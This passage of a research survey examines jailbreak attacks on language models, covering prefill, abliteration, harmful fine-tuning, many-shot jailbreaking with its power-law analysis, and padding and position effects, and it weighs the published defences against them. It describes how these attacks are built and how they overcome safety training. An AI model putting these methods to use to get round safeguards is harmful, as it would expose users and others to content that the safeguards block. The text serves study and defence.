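Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest success rate, 15.7%, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 8.3%. Five other models that accepted the prefill had rates between 0.5% and 3.3%. The last three, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B, scored zero because the service in front of each model rejected any request that ended with an assistant message. Their scores are therefore not evidence of how the models themselves would have behaved.

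These rates look tiny beside those of Struppek and colleagues, but they measure something else. Do divided successes by all attempts, whereas the larger study asked whether any of several attempts worked. If each attempt on Gemini 2.5 Flash had an independent 15.7% chance, an attacker who tried all 14 openings on one request would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.157)^14 ≈ 0.91

The true figure is probably lower, since successes tend to cluster on the easier requests.

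The test is weak evidence about prefill in particular. Do gives no success rate for the same requests without the false text, and the most effective openings also included a false earlier turn in which the assistant accepted an unrestricted role. One of the successes he prints is a single line of code that only displays a message. In his GPT-4o example, the prefill starts a JSON object, but the model starts a new one instead of completing it. He reached GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service, which may have treated the prefill as a finished turn and had the model begin a new reply. If so, the low success rates for GPT-4o (1.4%) and GPT-4o mini (0.5%) don't measure the effect of prefill.

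Trend Micro also has a commercial interest, because it sells the scanner that Do used and that the article recommends. The finding that some services reject prefill is easier to trust, because he quotes the error messages and Anthropic's documents confirm it for Claude.

### Anthropic's removal of prefill

Anthropic stopped accepting prefill on its public API with Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. The model's system card notes the change in a footnote about testing, and according to Do, the block covers every Claude 4.6 model. Later models also reject prefill. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5.1 lists an error for any request with a prefill, unchanged from Claude Fable 5, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the same error.

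The entries on prefill in both guides tell developers to use instructions in the system message instead, but give no reason for the change. The most direct public explanation of such a block comes from OpenAI's developer forum. An OpenAI engineer, quoted by Do, told a developer who had asked for prefill that the company had no plans to allow it because "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Anthropic may well have had the same concern. In the system card, Anthropic says it told the AI model grading its safety tests to discount behaviour that appeared only after a partial-turn prefill, since this no longer offers a real opportunity for misuse. This shows that Anthropic was aware of the risk, but doesn't establish why it removed the feature.

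Attackers can still insert complete false turns despite the block. Anthropic still tests for this by having an auditing model insert harmful turns attributed to Claude, and reports that Opus 4.6 was slightly less vulnerable than Opus 4.5.

### Why a block cannot protect downloadable weights

A prefill block is a check in the server's software that returns an error if the last message in a request belongs to the assistant, so the model never receives the text. Someone who runs downloaded weights also controls the server and can leave the check out. According to Do, three widely used programs for running models, Ollama, vLLM and TGI, do not include this check by default. A library that runs its assistant on one of these programs could add the check to stop its own readers from prefilling replies, but it could not stop anyone who downloads the same model.

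Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1. Do had no success with it because Amazon's cloud service rejected his requests, but Struppek and colleagues ran a version of R1 themselves and got harmful replies to over 90% of requests with a single strategy.

People who have the weights can also change them. One common method, abliteration, finds the direction in the model's internal activity that best distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and edits the weights to remove it, which largely removes refusals. When Struppek and colleagues tested abliterated copies of three models, 78% to 98% of the requests succeeded without any prefill. A separate model compared the answers for detail and clarity, and usually picked the prefilled ones for GPT-OSS and the abliterated ones for Qwen3-Next. Qi and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama 2's chat version on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose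 from 1.5% to 87.9% after six small updates. The updates changed the first few tokens of its replies the most.

### Training refusals that start late

For open-weight models, resistance to prefill has to come from training. Qi and colleagues proposed adding training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. The library's developer could write replies that start to describe the last chapter, stop, and explain that the assistant doesn't reveal endings. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, this kind of training made the chat model diverge more from its base model at later positions in the reply, and it often made the model more robust to prefill and other attacks.

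Other training methods can also affect tokens deeper in a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged method with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Across three models, suppression between positions 20 and 100 averaged 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. The models trained in stages also resisted prefill better. The standard method had some effect at these depths too, so "shallow" means that most of the effect, but not all of it, is on the early tokens. These figures measure the suppression of particular unsafe replies, which is a weaker result than producing a refusal instead.

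Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained refusals against many different openings. Their method is mainly a defence against abliteration. It makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the direction that an attacker would remove, while other parts of the training preserve the model's normal refusals and answers. One further part deals with prefill. For each harmful request x, the method draws an opening π from a pool of compliant ones and minimises the negative log-likelihood of the refusal r that the model would normally give:

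−log P(r | x, π)

Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a text, so lowering it makes the refusal more likely after that opening. The method draws a new opening at every step so that the model learns to resist more than one phrase.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the INSEP defence reduced the average harm score under a prefill attack from 0.101 to 0.022, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model kept its mathematical and general knowledge, and refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, from 5.1% to 6.4%. Two defences designed only against abliteration made the prefill attack more effective, raising the score to 0.302 and 0.528. Latent adversarial training lowered the score to 0.002, but that model answered the question directly only 83% of the time, compared with 99% for both INSEP and the undefended model.

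The undefended score of 0.101 was already low, which suggests the attack was mild. Brugere and colleagues give a generic offer of help as an example of the openings they tested, and Struppek and colleagues found such openings among the least effective. The comparison with the undefended model also does not separate the effect of the prefill training from that of the rest of the method. The models had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion. Brugere and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning, so an attacker with the weights might still be able to train the late refusals away.

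## How does the effect grow with the number of fabricated dialogues?

The false histories described so far contain one or a few planted replies. A programmer who controls the history can plant hundreds, as long as they fit in the context window. To attack the library assistant this way, the programmer might fabricate 200 exchanges, called shots, in which a reader asks how a novel ends and the assistant gives the ending, then add a real question about a different novel. The programmer doesn't have to know how that novel ends, because the shots only show the assistant answering questions of that kind.

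The earliest versions of the attack used only a few shots. Rao and colleagues proposed one in 2023 as "few-shot hacking", and Wei, Wang and Wang studied the idea the same year as the "in-context attack". In 2024, Anthropic extended it to hundreds of shots and measured how the effect grows. That study tested only models from 2023, so its success rates are now of historical interest only, but later researchers still use its methods and dispute some of its conclusions.

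### From one shot to hundreds

To get enough shots, the researchers generated question-and-answer pairs with a model that they had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled the pairs, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and the target model, added the real question and sent everything as one request. Prompts of different lengths ended with the same questions, so that differences between questions would not obscure the trend. Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0.

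There were three types of task. In one, the real question was a harmful request from one of four categories. In another, the model answered yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. In the third, users asked harmless questions and the fabricated assistant insulted them. Claude 2.0 itself sorted the replies to harmful requests into refusals and potentially harmful answers. It classified about 98% of 2,000 human-labelled replies correctly, but it did not check whether the answers were accurate.

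| Shots | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Anthropic reports that the attack had no effect on Claude 2.0 at 5 shots and worked consistently at 256. For the harmful requests, "consistently" means in every category, not necessarily on every attempt. The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate showed no sign of levelling off. At about 340 tokens per shot, a 4,000-token window, typical at the start of 2023, would have held about a dozen shots. With that few shots, Claude 2.0 refused nearly all of these requests.

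Insults needed far fewer shots. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 shots and more than 90% of the time after 256. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on the psychopathy questions, and about 128 shots were enough to make every model give the undesirable answer almost every time. This result covers more models than any other in the study, but it is also the mildest kind of failure. To answer yes or no, a model only has to pick up which of the two words fits the pattern, whereas a harmful request calls for a full answer that safety training taught the model to withhold.

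A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench and used GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests. The best attack that HarmBench's developers had tried on Claude 2.0 without access to its weights had a 2% success rate.

### The power law

Success rates are a poor guide when an attack almost never works. If a model complies once in 100,000 attempts with one shot and once in 1,000 with four, a test of a few hundred requests will probably record zero both times. The researchers therefore also took a harmful answer that they had already written and computed the negative log-likelihood the model gave it. This number changes even when the model would almost never produce the answer. Averaged over many questions, it followed a power law in the number of shots, n:

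−E[log P(harmful answer | n shots)] = C n^(−a) + K

C sets the level at one shot, a sets how fast the value falls as shots are added, and K is a floor that no number of shots can get below. If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(negative log-likelihood) = log C − a log n

This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Its intercept is log C and its steepness is a, so researchers speak of the attack's intercept and slope.

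Suppose the library assistant has the invented values C = 8, a = 0.5 and K = 0. With one shot, the negative log-likelihood is 8, so the assistant gives the murderer's name with a probability of e^(−8), or about 0.03%. Each fourfold increase in shots halves the negative log-likelihood, which falls to 2 with 16 shots, 1 with 64 and 0.5 with 256. The probability rises to 14% with 16 shots, 37% with 64 and 61% with 256.

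The percentages in this example are geometric means, because the law averages logarithms. If the assistant gives away one ending with a probability of 90% and another with a probability of 0.1%, the geometric mean is 3%, while the ordinary average is 45%. The percentages also differ from attack success rates, because the law concerns one particular answer and a model can comply in many different words. For the harmful requests in the study, the negative log-likelihood was in the hundreds, because every token of a long answer adds to it. The probability of any one such answer is practically zero, even when the model is very likely to write something equally harmful.

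If safety training doubles C to 16, the assistant needs four times as many shots to reach each level. To reach a negative log-likelihood of L when K is zero, the attacker needs

n = (C / L)^(1/a)

shots, so doubling C multiplies the number by 2^(1/a), which is 4 when a is 0.5. Halving the slope has a very different effect.

| Negative log-likelihood | Probability | Shots needed if C = 8, a = 0.5 | Shots needed if C = 16, a = 0.5 | Shots needed if C = 8, a = 0.25 |
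|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03% | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 14% | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| 1 | 37% | 64 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 256 | 1,024 | 65,536 |

The formula is an empirical fit, and the study gives no error bars. It fails at zero shots, where n^(−a) is infinite. Anthropic found that a modified version, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−a) + K, described some of the data better at small n. The extra constant n_c is roughly the number of shots at which the power law begins to hold.

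### Learning from examples

In in-context learning, a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, if the prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next word. Anthropic proposed that many-shot jailbreaking works the same way, with the fabricated exchanges serving as examples of answering whatever the user asks.

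To test this, the researchers gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 growing numbers of examples from six harmless question sets, including trivia and logic problems. The negative log-likelihood of the correct answers also followed power laws. This similarity suggests a shared mechanism, but many processes produce power laws, and the researchers claim only "some evidence" of one.

The researchers also showed how such a law could arise in a simplified model. Suppose that one component of the network turns each shot i into a list of numbers, v_i, and passes on the average

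h_n = (1/n) Σ_i v_i

If the shots are random draws, this average settles towards a fixed value v as n grows, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The rest of the network turns the average into a probability of compliance. A Taylor expansion then gives

expected probability with n shots ≈ limit + c/n

where c depends on how much the shots vary and on how the network responds to that variation. The gap to the limit therefore shrinks as a power law. But the exponent in this model is always 1, so it cannot explain why slopes differ, and nobody showed in this study that Claude 2.0 contains such a component.

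Hao and colleagues and Miao and colleagues found that openly harmful histories worked less well than mild ones, which seems to conflict with in-context learning as an explanation. But those histories contained only a few exchanges, and Claude 2.0 also resisted small numbers of openly harmful examples. Imitation may be strong enough to overcome safety training after 200 examples but not after three.

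Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, looked for this accumulation inside two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They kept the harmful question fixed while adding shots, recorded the model's internal state at the end of the question, and plotted these states on a map made from isolated harmful and harmless questions. As they added shots, the model's representation of the question came to resemble that of a question it would answer. With one shot, the states lay among those for harmful questions. With 16 shots, they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side, and the states for 2, 4 and 8 shots fell in between, in order.

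Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning. Let Z be the internal state for the question, θ the model's weights and L_i the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer in shot i. They argue that N shots move the state by approximately

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σ_i ∇_θ Z · ∇_θ L_i

where η is a step size. This is the change that one small step of training on the same N answers would cause. The comparison makes the strength of the attack less surprising, given that Qi and colleagues undid most of Llama 2's safety training with 100 harmful examples. Unlike real fine-tuning, the effect disappears with the conversation.

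Chen and colleagues' derivation is weaker than their measurements of the drift. It assumes that the model's processing of the shots acts like gradient descent, and it keeps only the first-order terms. The formula also divides by N, so it describes an average over the shots and doesn't explain why the state should keep moving as the attacker adds more of them, unless the step size also grows. The measurements are limited too, because the plots stop at 16 shots and show only two dimensions of a much larger internal state.

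### What the shots need to contain

Because an attacker may not have examples of the exact behaviour they want, Anthropic tested deceptive requests after shots on other subjects. Shots about discrimination alone failed, but shots from every category except deception worked about as well as shots that included it. In most categories, the success rate was lower when the shots left out the target's own subject, but still rose with the number of shots. The researchers concluded that a long and varied enough set of examples might work for any request. This fits in-context learning, since a model learns a narrow rule from narrow examples. It may learn only to reveal borrowing histories if every shot shows the library assistant doing that, but may learn that it has no rules at all if the shots show the assistant breaking a dozen different ones.

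When the researchers changed the labels that marked the two speakers in the shots, the intercept moved but the slope stayed about the same. The changed labels seemed to make the attack somewhat stronger, perhaps because safety training had used only the normal ones. The model may process unfamiliar labels much as it does the normal ones, since its representations of arbitrary speaker names came to resemble those of the real user and assistant labels over the first few exchanges. A filter that looks only for the normal labels would therefore miss versions that work just as well.

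Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, reached different conclusions about the content of the shots. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and 50 clearly harmful requests, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. They filled the same window with 128, 512 or 2,048 shots, of roughly 1,000, 250 or 60 tokens each. The success rate depended mainly on the total length rather than the number of shots. Shots on varied subjects had no consistent advantage over shots on a single subject. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones.

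The success rate also didn't rise steadily. It had an early peak at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. A power law with a positive slope cannot produce that shape.

Several differences between the studies could account for this. In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues put an adversarial instruction before the shots. With a harmless instruction, the early peak mostly disappeared and only the late rise remained, so the peak was probably due more to the instruction than to the shots. They also took their shots from public datasets, whereas Anthropic generated new ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar harmful examples may be more effective, and developers may well have used the public ones in safety training. Meta has reported that it trained Llama 3.1 specifically against many-shot attacks, which might make harmful shots less effective without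 affecting harmless ones.

A comparison with a base model supports this last explanation. Before Meta's chat training, Llama 3.1 8B complied more after harmful shots and was hardly affected by harmless ones, as expected from in-context learning. After it, the model resisted harmful shots better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. However, harmless shots also show an assistant answering every question, so a model could still learn from them to answer the next one.

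Prompt length seems to have its own effect on these models, because even meaningless filler raised the success rate in this study, although *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) found random text much less effective than relevant text on Llama 3.1 8B. A rising success rate in many-shot jailbreaking therefore doesn't by itself prove that the model is learning from the shots. Testing this properly requires a control prompt of the same length, which Anthropic's main results do not include. Anthropic's failed attack with discrimination shots serves as a partial control, since those prompts were also long.

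### Larger models

Anthropic compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that the attack generally needed fewer shots to work on larger ones. Their slopes were steeper, meaning they learned faster from the examples. If this held generally, each new generation would be easier to attack this way unless developers found a specific remedy.

In the same study, however, the researchers fitted a law with separate terms for the number of shots and model size to an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters. In this law, larger models start from a lower value, but the slope is the same for every size. The law accurately described results on two harmless test sets but did not fit the psychopathy questions. Larger models did better with examples on all these tasks, but the study does not settle whether they always learn faster from each additional example.

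Many-shot results also can't be assumed to hold for other jailbreaks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects published findings on model size and safety, and lists the many-shot result as the only jailbreak finding in which safety clearly gets worse with size. Other researchers found that human testers had more trouble breaking larger models trained with human feedback, and that larger models learned more efficiently from examples of attacks. One comparison of models between 7 and 70 billion parameters found no relation between size and vulnerability within model families. Canale notes that most such comparisons cover only two to five sizes. Making a model bigger probably improves both its grasp of what is harmful and its ability to learn from a prompt, and the second improvement helps attacks that rely on that learning.

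### What training changes

Anthropic measured the power law at successive points during ordinary safety training. This training used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it generates replies and receives rewards or penalties. Both methods raised the intercept, which made harmful answers less likely at any given number of shots, but neither reduced the slope.

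The researchers then trained models specifically to resist the attack. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote prompts with up to 10 shots, mixing harmless and harmful questions and answers, and always ended with a harmless reply to the last question. They tested the trained model with up to 30 shots. For reinforcement learning, they used a smaller version of Claude 2.0 and penalised its harmful replies to such prompts. The intercept rose again, and the slope for harmful shots stayed much the same. Harmless shots stopped having any effect after enough supervised training, because the model already gave harmless answers without them.

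In the invented example, this kind of training corresponds to the column with C = 16. The attacker can still reach 61% but needs four times as many shots. If training had halved the slope instead, reaching 61% would take 65,536 shots. A slope of zero would make the number of shots irrelevant. Training could also raise the floor K. With K = 2, the probability could never exceed 14%. Anthropic saw no significant change in K either.

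But nobody can send an unlimited prompt, so a high enough intercept may be sufficient. At 340 tokens per shot, the 1,050,000-token window of GPT-6 Astra would hold about 3,000 shots. In the example, 1,024 shots would take up about 350,000 tokens, so doubling C would not protect a model with a window that large. If C were raised to about 28, reaching the 61% level would take slightly more shots than the window holds. A developer can rely on the intercept as long as the window stays the same, but has to check again after enlarging it. Shrinking the window would also work, but the model could then no longer read the long documents that users want it to read.

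Attackers can also lower the intercept, C, again. When Anthropic combined many-shot jailbreaking with a simple attack based on competing objectives, the success rate rose at every prompt length. In the HarmBench tests, combinations with other jailbreaks raised the success rate from 31% to about 40%. Halving C would cut the required number of shots to a quarter when a is 0.5. The researchers doubted that a higher intercept could be a lasting defence mainly because attackers can lower it in this way.

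*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) challenged the finding that training does not change the slope. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study. The pair fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, which included ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks followed by a proper reply. They combined this with input sanitisation, in which the operator strips the template's real role markers from the user's input. An attacker then has to use imitation markers, as half of the attacks in the training data did. Two AI judges assessed the model's replies to the longest attacks tested, which had 28 shots for the third set of harmful questions and 48 for the others.

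| Share of replies judged appropriate | Original model | Original model, markers stripped | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, markers stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 54–56% | 99% | 98% | 97–98% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 78–79% | 100% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 27–46% | 97–100% | 98–99% |

Fine-tuning also flattened the slope, which is negative when more shots make the bad answer more likely. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001. For the first set of harmful questions, it remained negative, at −0.011.

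Ackerman and Panickssery believe that their training generalised better because it included imitation markers, but the number of shots used in training may matter just as much. They trained on attacks with 8 to 49 shots, or up to 65 for insults, and tested with at most 48. The earlier study trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30. A model may resist attacks of the lengths it was trained on and still fail against longer ones, so the 2025 result is not yet evidence that the slope stays flat with hundreds of shots.

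Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that, for the first set of harmful questions, jailbreaks of the fine-tuned model would begin at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. However, Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so an attacker may well have room for 256 shots. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer attacks might solve this problem, which would be straightforward to test.

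Stripping the markers may not work as well on stronger models either. The two researchers suspect that it worked partly because Llama 3.1 8B sometimes failed to recognise the imitation markers as a dialogue. A more capable model would be more likely to follow them, as Claude 2.0 did with arbitrary names.

The fine-tuning did little damage to ordinary abilities. The model still learned a new task from examples as well as before, so this protection against many-shot attacks did not require giving up in-context learning. It refused fewer harmless requests than before, and its score on a conversation test fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10. But when the judges compared replies in long harmless conversations side by side, they preferred the original model's in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model had lost some of the explanatory style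 it had gained from Meta's training.

### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

An operator can also add text to the prompt before the model reads it. Anthropic tested two ways of doing this on Claude 2.0 with 256 harmful questions. The first puts examples of refusals at the start of the prompt, a defense Wei, Wang and Wang had proposed along with their in-context attack. Twenty examples lowered the success rate of a 205-shot attack only from 61% to 54%. The second puts a warning before the attack and a short reminder after it, telling the model that the question might be a trick and that it can refuse. This cut the success rate to 2% and worked about as well against shorter attacks. The paper's main text attributes these figures to deceptive requests, but its appendix describes a mixture of all four categories. The 61% starting point fits the mixture better, since deceptive requests alone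 had succeeded 73% of the time.

If the attack works by example, it makes sense that adding refusals had only a weak effect, because 205 compliant answers outnumbered the 20 refusals and came after them. An operator could add more refusals, but would have to keep adding them as the attacker added compliant answers. The warning describes what may be happening instead of offering counterexamples, and part of it comes right before the reply. The experiment doesn't show which of these features mattered. The researchers didn't measure whether the warning made Claude 2.0 refuse harmless questions, and left that for later work.

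Chen and colleagues report that placing a single refusal example after the user's question substantially reduced the success of many-shot and related attacks on both open-weight and API-only models, while preserving performance on ordinary tasks. Their main tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the library's case, the operator's software would add an exchange just before the assistant's real reply, in which a reader asks for an ending and the assistant declines.

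Their explanation is that the refusal pushes the model's representation of the question back towards the harmful region. That can't be quite right, because these models process text from left to right, so text after the question cannot change the representation already formed of it. The refusal can still affect the reply, which draws on everything before it. Position is therefore a simpler explanation for why one refusal at the end should have more effect than 20 at the beginning. However, the two studies used different models, and no experiment has yet tested the same refusal in both positions.

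The most recent model tested in the three later studies is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and Chen and colleagues used it to test their defence, not to fit a new power law. The slope for a current model with a million-token window could be steeper than Claude 2.0's, because the model learns better from examples, or close to zero, if its developer has trained it on long attacks.

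## Does a longer prompt weaken refusals by itself?

The examples in a many-shot prompt give the model evidence of how it is supposed to behave. To test whether length matters without that evidence, researchers add padding, which is harmless text that doesn't demonstrate any behaviour. Fifty pages on gardening added to an unrelated question would be padding.

### Length as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked out mathematically how a prompt that does carry evidence could overcome safety training. They treat a language model as a mixture of two components, one well behaved and one ill behaved. If P₊(s) and P₋(s) are the probabilities that these components give to a text s, the model's own probability is

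P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1 − α) P₊(s)

where α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read anything. The idea is that pre-training text comes from many sources with different habits. For the library assistant, P₊ might resemble the writing of a discreet librarian, and P₋ that of a gossip who gives away every ending.

A prompt changes the weights according to Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. After the model has read s, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component are

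α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

A sentence that reveals a murderer is more likely to come from the gossip, so it raises the odds that the gossip is the source, while one about opening hours is about equally likely from either source and leaves those odds unchanged.

Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence written by the ill-behaved component raises the logarithm of the odds by at least β on average. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and 0.5 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.65. If every sentence contributes exactly β, the log odds after n sentences are

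log(α / (1 − α)) + βn

The odds are even when this sum is zero, which happens at about log(1/α) / β sentences. If α is one in a million and β is 0.5, that is 13.8 / 0.5 = 27.6, so the attacker needs 28 sentences.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the ill-behaved component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.015% |
| 20 | 2.2% |
| 28 | 55% |
| 40 | 99.8% |

The model would seem safe for the first twenty sentences, and most of the change would come in the next dozen or so. Making the bad behaviour rarer gives little protection. If safety training reduced α to one in a billion, the attacker would need only 14 more sentences, 42 in total.

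The theorem itself gives every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. Suppose the ill-behaved component's average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. Then some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need not exceed

(1/β) (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

With ε = 0.1, this comes to about 35 sentences in the example. Wolf and colleagues extended the result to several common protections. A well-behaved opening text, such as a system message, increases the required length in proportion to its own length. The model's own well-behaved replies also increase it, which fits the idea that one refusal makes another more likely. If the operator draws N replies and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs log(N)/β more sentences, or about nine more when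 N is 100.

### What the theorem assumes

The paper's abstract applies the result to any behaviour that a model has some chance of showing, within the limits of the framework. The framework requires the ill-behaved component to have a fixed weight α for texts of every length and to stay ill behaved after every prompt. Each new sentence must also continue to distinguish that component from the other one.

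The theorem's important assumption is that one lapse makes the next more likely. Suppose instead that the library assistant gives away an ending once in every 1,000 requests, whatever came before. The probability that it gives away two in a row is one in a million, and ten in a row one in 10^30. A component that kept giving away endings could not have a fixed weight in this model, because long runs of spoilers would then be more probable than they are. The theorem would not apply, and no prompt could make the assistant more likely to give away an ending. Fabricated histories and many-shot prompts suggest that in real models one lapse often does make the next more likely, but the theorem cannot show that it must, or that safety training could not change this.

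The value of β may not stay constant either. Wolf and colleagues note that if β shrinks as the prompt grows, the required prompt length follows a different law. A fixed β also predicts a different curve from the power law that Anthropic measured for many-shot jailbreaking.

Nobody can extract the ill-behaved component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues approximated it by fine-tuning a copy of Llama 2 13B's chat version to show the undesirable side of a trait, such as agreeableness. They then drew prompts from the copy. For agreeableness, β was about 20 nats per sentence, enough for one sentence to multiply the odds by almost 500 million. They estimated that about three sentences would turn the original model's replies bad, and the replies did change at around that length. A default system message delayed the change by about one sentence.

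These experiments illustrate the mechanism on a 2023 model, but they concern personality and political opinions, not requests that the model normally refuses. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, whereas a harmful answer may run to several pages. For the base model, β was about a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with a prompt.

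Length has no effect of its own in this theory. Adding a thousand sentences to a prompt doesn't change the odds if both components assign those sentences the same probability. If fifty pages on gardening make the assistant more likely to name the murderer, the theory needs either another mechanism or a reason why the gardening text counts as evidence.

### Padding in practice

*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* reports one of the main padding experiments. The researchers took 80 requests from HarmBench and had Llama 3.1 8B write harmless, educational passages about each request's subject. They placed the request before these passages and measured success with HarmBench's classifier.

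| Model | Success without padding | Success with padding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% |

On Llama, padding added about 28 successful requests out of 80, far too many to attribute to chance. The changes were about five requests on Gemini and three on Mistral, so they may be due to chance. All four models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

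The paper concludes that length is a primary cause of the loss of safety, even when the text is harmless. One of its own comparisons weakens this conclusion, because the effect was much smaller when the researchers padded prompts for Llama 3.1 8B with unrelated HTML, the code of web pages. They suggest that relevant text draws a model's attention away from the harmful request, whereas the model mostly ignores irrelevant text.

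The relevant passages may also have given the model evidence that the request was legitimate. A question that follows an educational text on the same subject looks like schoolwork, and a textbook-like answer is the natural continuation. Miao and colleagues likewise found that a harmful request succeeded more often when they made it look more legitimate. The padded prompts also presented the request as a task based on the accompanying text, so the researchers changed more than the length. For the library assistant, ten pages on how detective novelists construct their plots might make a question about the murderer look like part of a literature lesson, while ten pages on gardening would not.

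Kim and colleagues tried *lorem ipsum*, the imitation Latin that designers use as dummy text, as meaningless filler on Llama models. It raised the success rate at least as much as harmful examples did. Ordinary prose also worked, but success reached its early peak at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, later than with question-and-answer examples.

However, these prompts all began with the study's adversarial instruction, a role-play jailbreak. In their main experiments, the researchers tried a harmless instruction only with harmful examples, not with meaningless text. The results therefore show that padding can strengthen another jailbreak, but not that it can defeat a refusal alone. This may explain why meaningless text had a large effect in their study while the HTML had little, since the prompts in the HTML comparison contained no role-play instruction. Those prompts may also have been shorter.

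### When the model also loses ability

Long prompts can make a model worse at its work as well as less likely to refuse. An attack succeeds only if the model both answers and gives a harmful answer of some use. If R is the share of requests it refuses and C is the share of its other replies that are useful to the attacker, then

success rate = (1 − R) × C

Suppose the library assistant refuses 40% of questions about endings and names the right murderer in 90% of its other replies. The success rate is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. With a very long prompt, it refuses only 10% of the questions but names the right murderer in 60% of its other replies, because it confuses the novel with others mentioned in the padding. The success rate is still 54%, although refusals have fallen by three quarters.

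Something like this seems to have happened with Mistral 7B. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* reports that the model refused less and less often as the padding grew, while the attack's success rate fell slightly. The lower success rate therefore doesn't show that Mistral's safety training held up. A more capable model with the same weakness might have produced harmful answers.

The share of replies without a refusal can also overstate how often models comply, because the researchers identified refusals by looking for stock phrases at the start of a reply. If a model summarises the padding and misses the request, its reply counts as not refusing, even though the model has not agreed to anything. Studies of long prompts need to report both measures, and preferably also how well the model does on harmless tasks of the same length.

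### The position of the request

The same researchers placed the request at different points in a prompt of about 20,000 tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack steadily became less successful and refusals more common as the request moved from the beginning to the end. On Qwen2.5 7B, the attack also succeeded most often with the request at the beginning. Both success and refusals were rarest when the request was between a quarter and halfway through, apparently because the model overlooked it.

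The researchers suggest two causes. First, language models tend to give more weight to nearby text, and when the request comes first, thousands of harmless tokens separate it from the reply. Second, safety training mostly consists of requests followed immediately by refusals, so a request followed by a long text is unfamiliar, which is another case of mismatched generalisation. The experiment does not distinguish between the two, since both predict that a request at the end is safest.

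Position also mattered for an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in steps. The researchers tested a GPT-4o agent that controls a web browser. In every style of attack they tried, it complied more often when the harmful task came first in its instructions. Only the task's position changed, so prompt length can't explain the difference.

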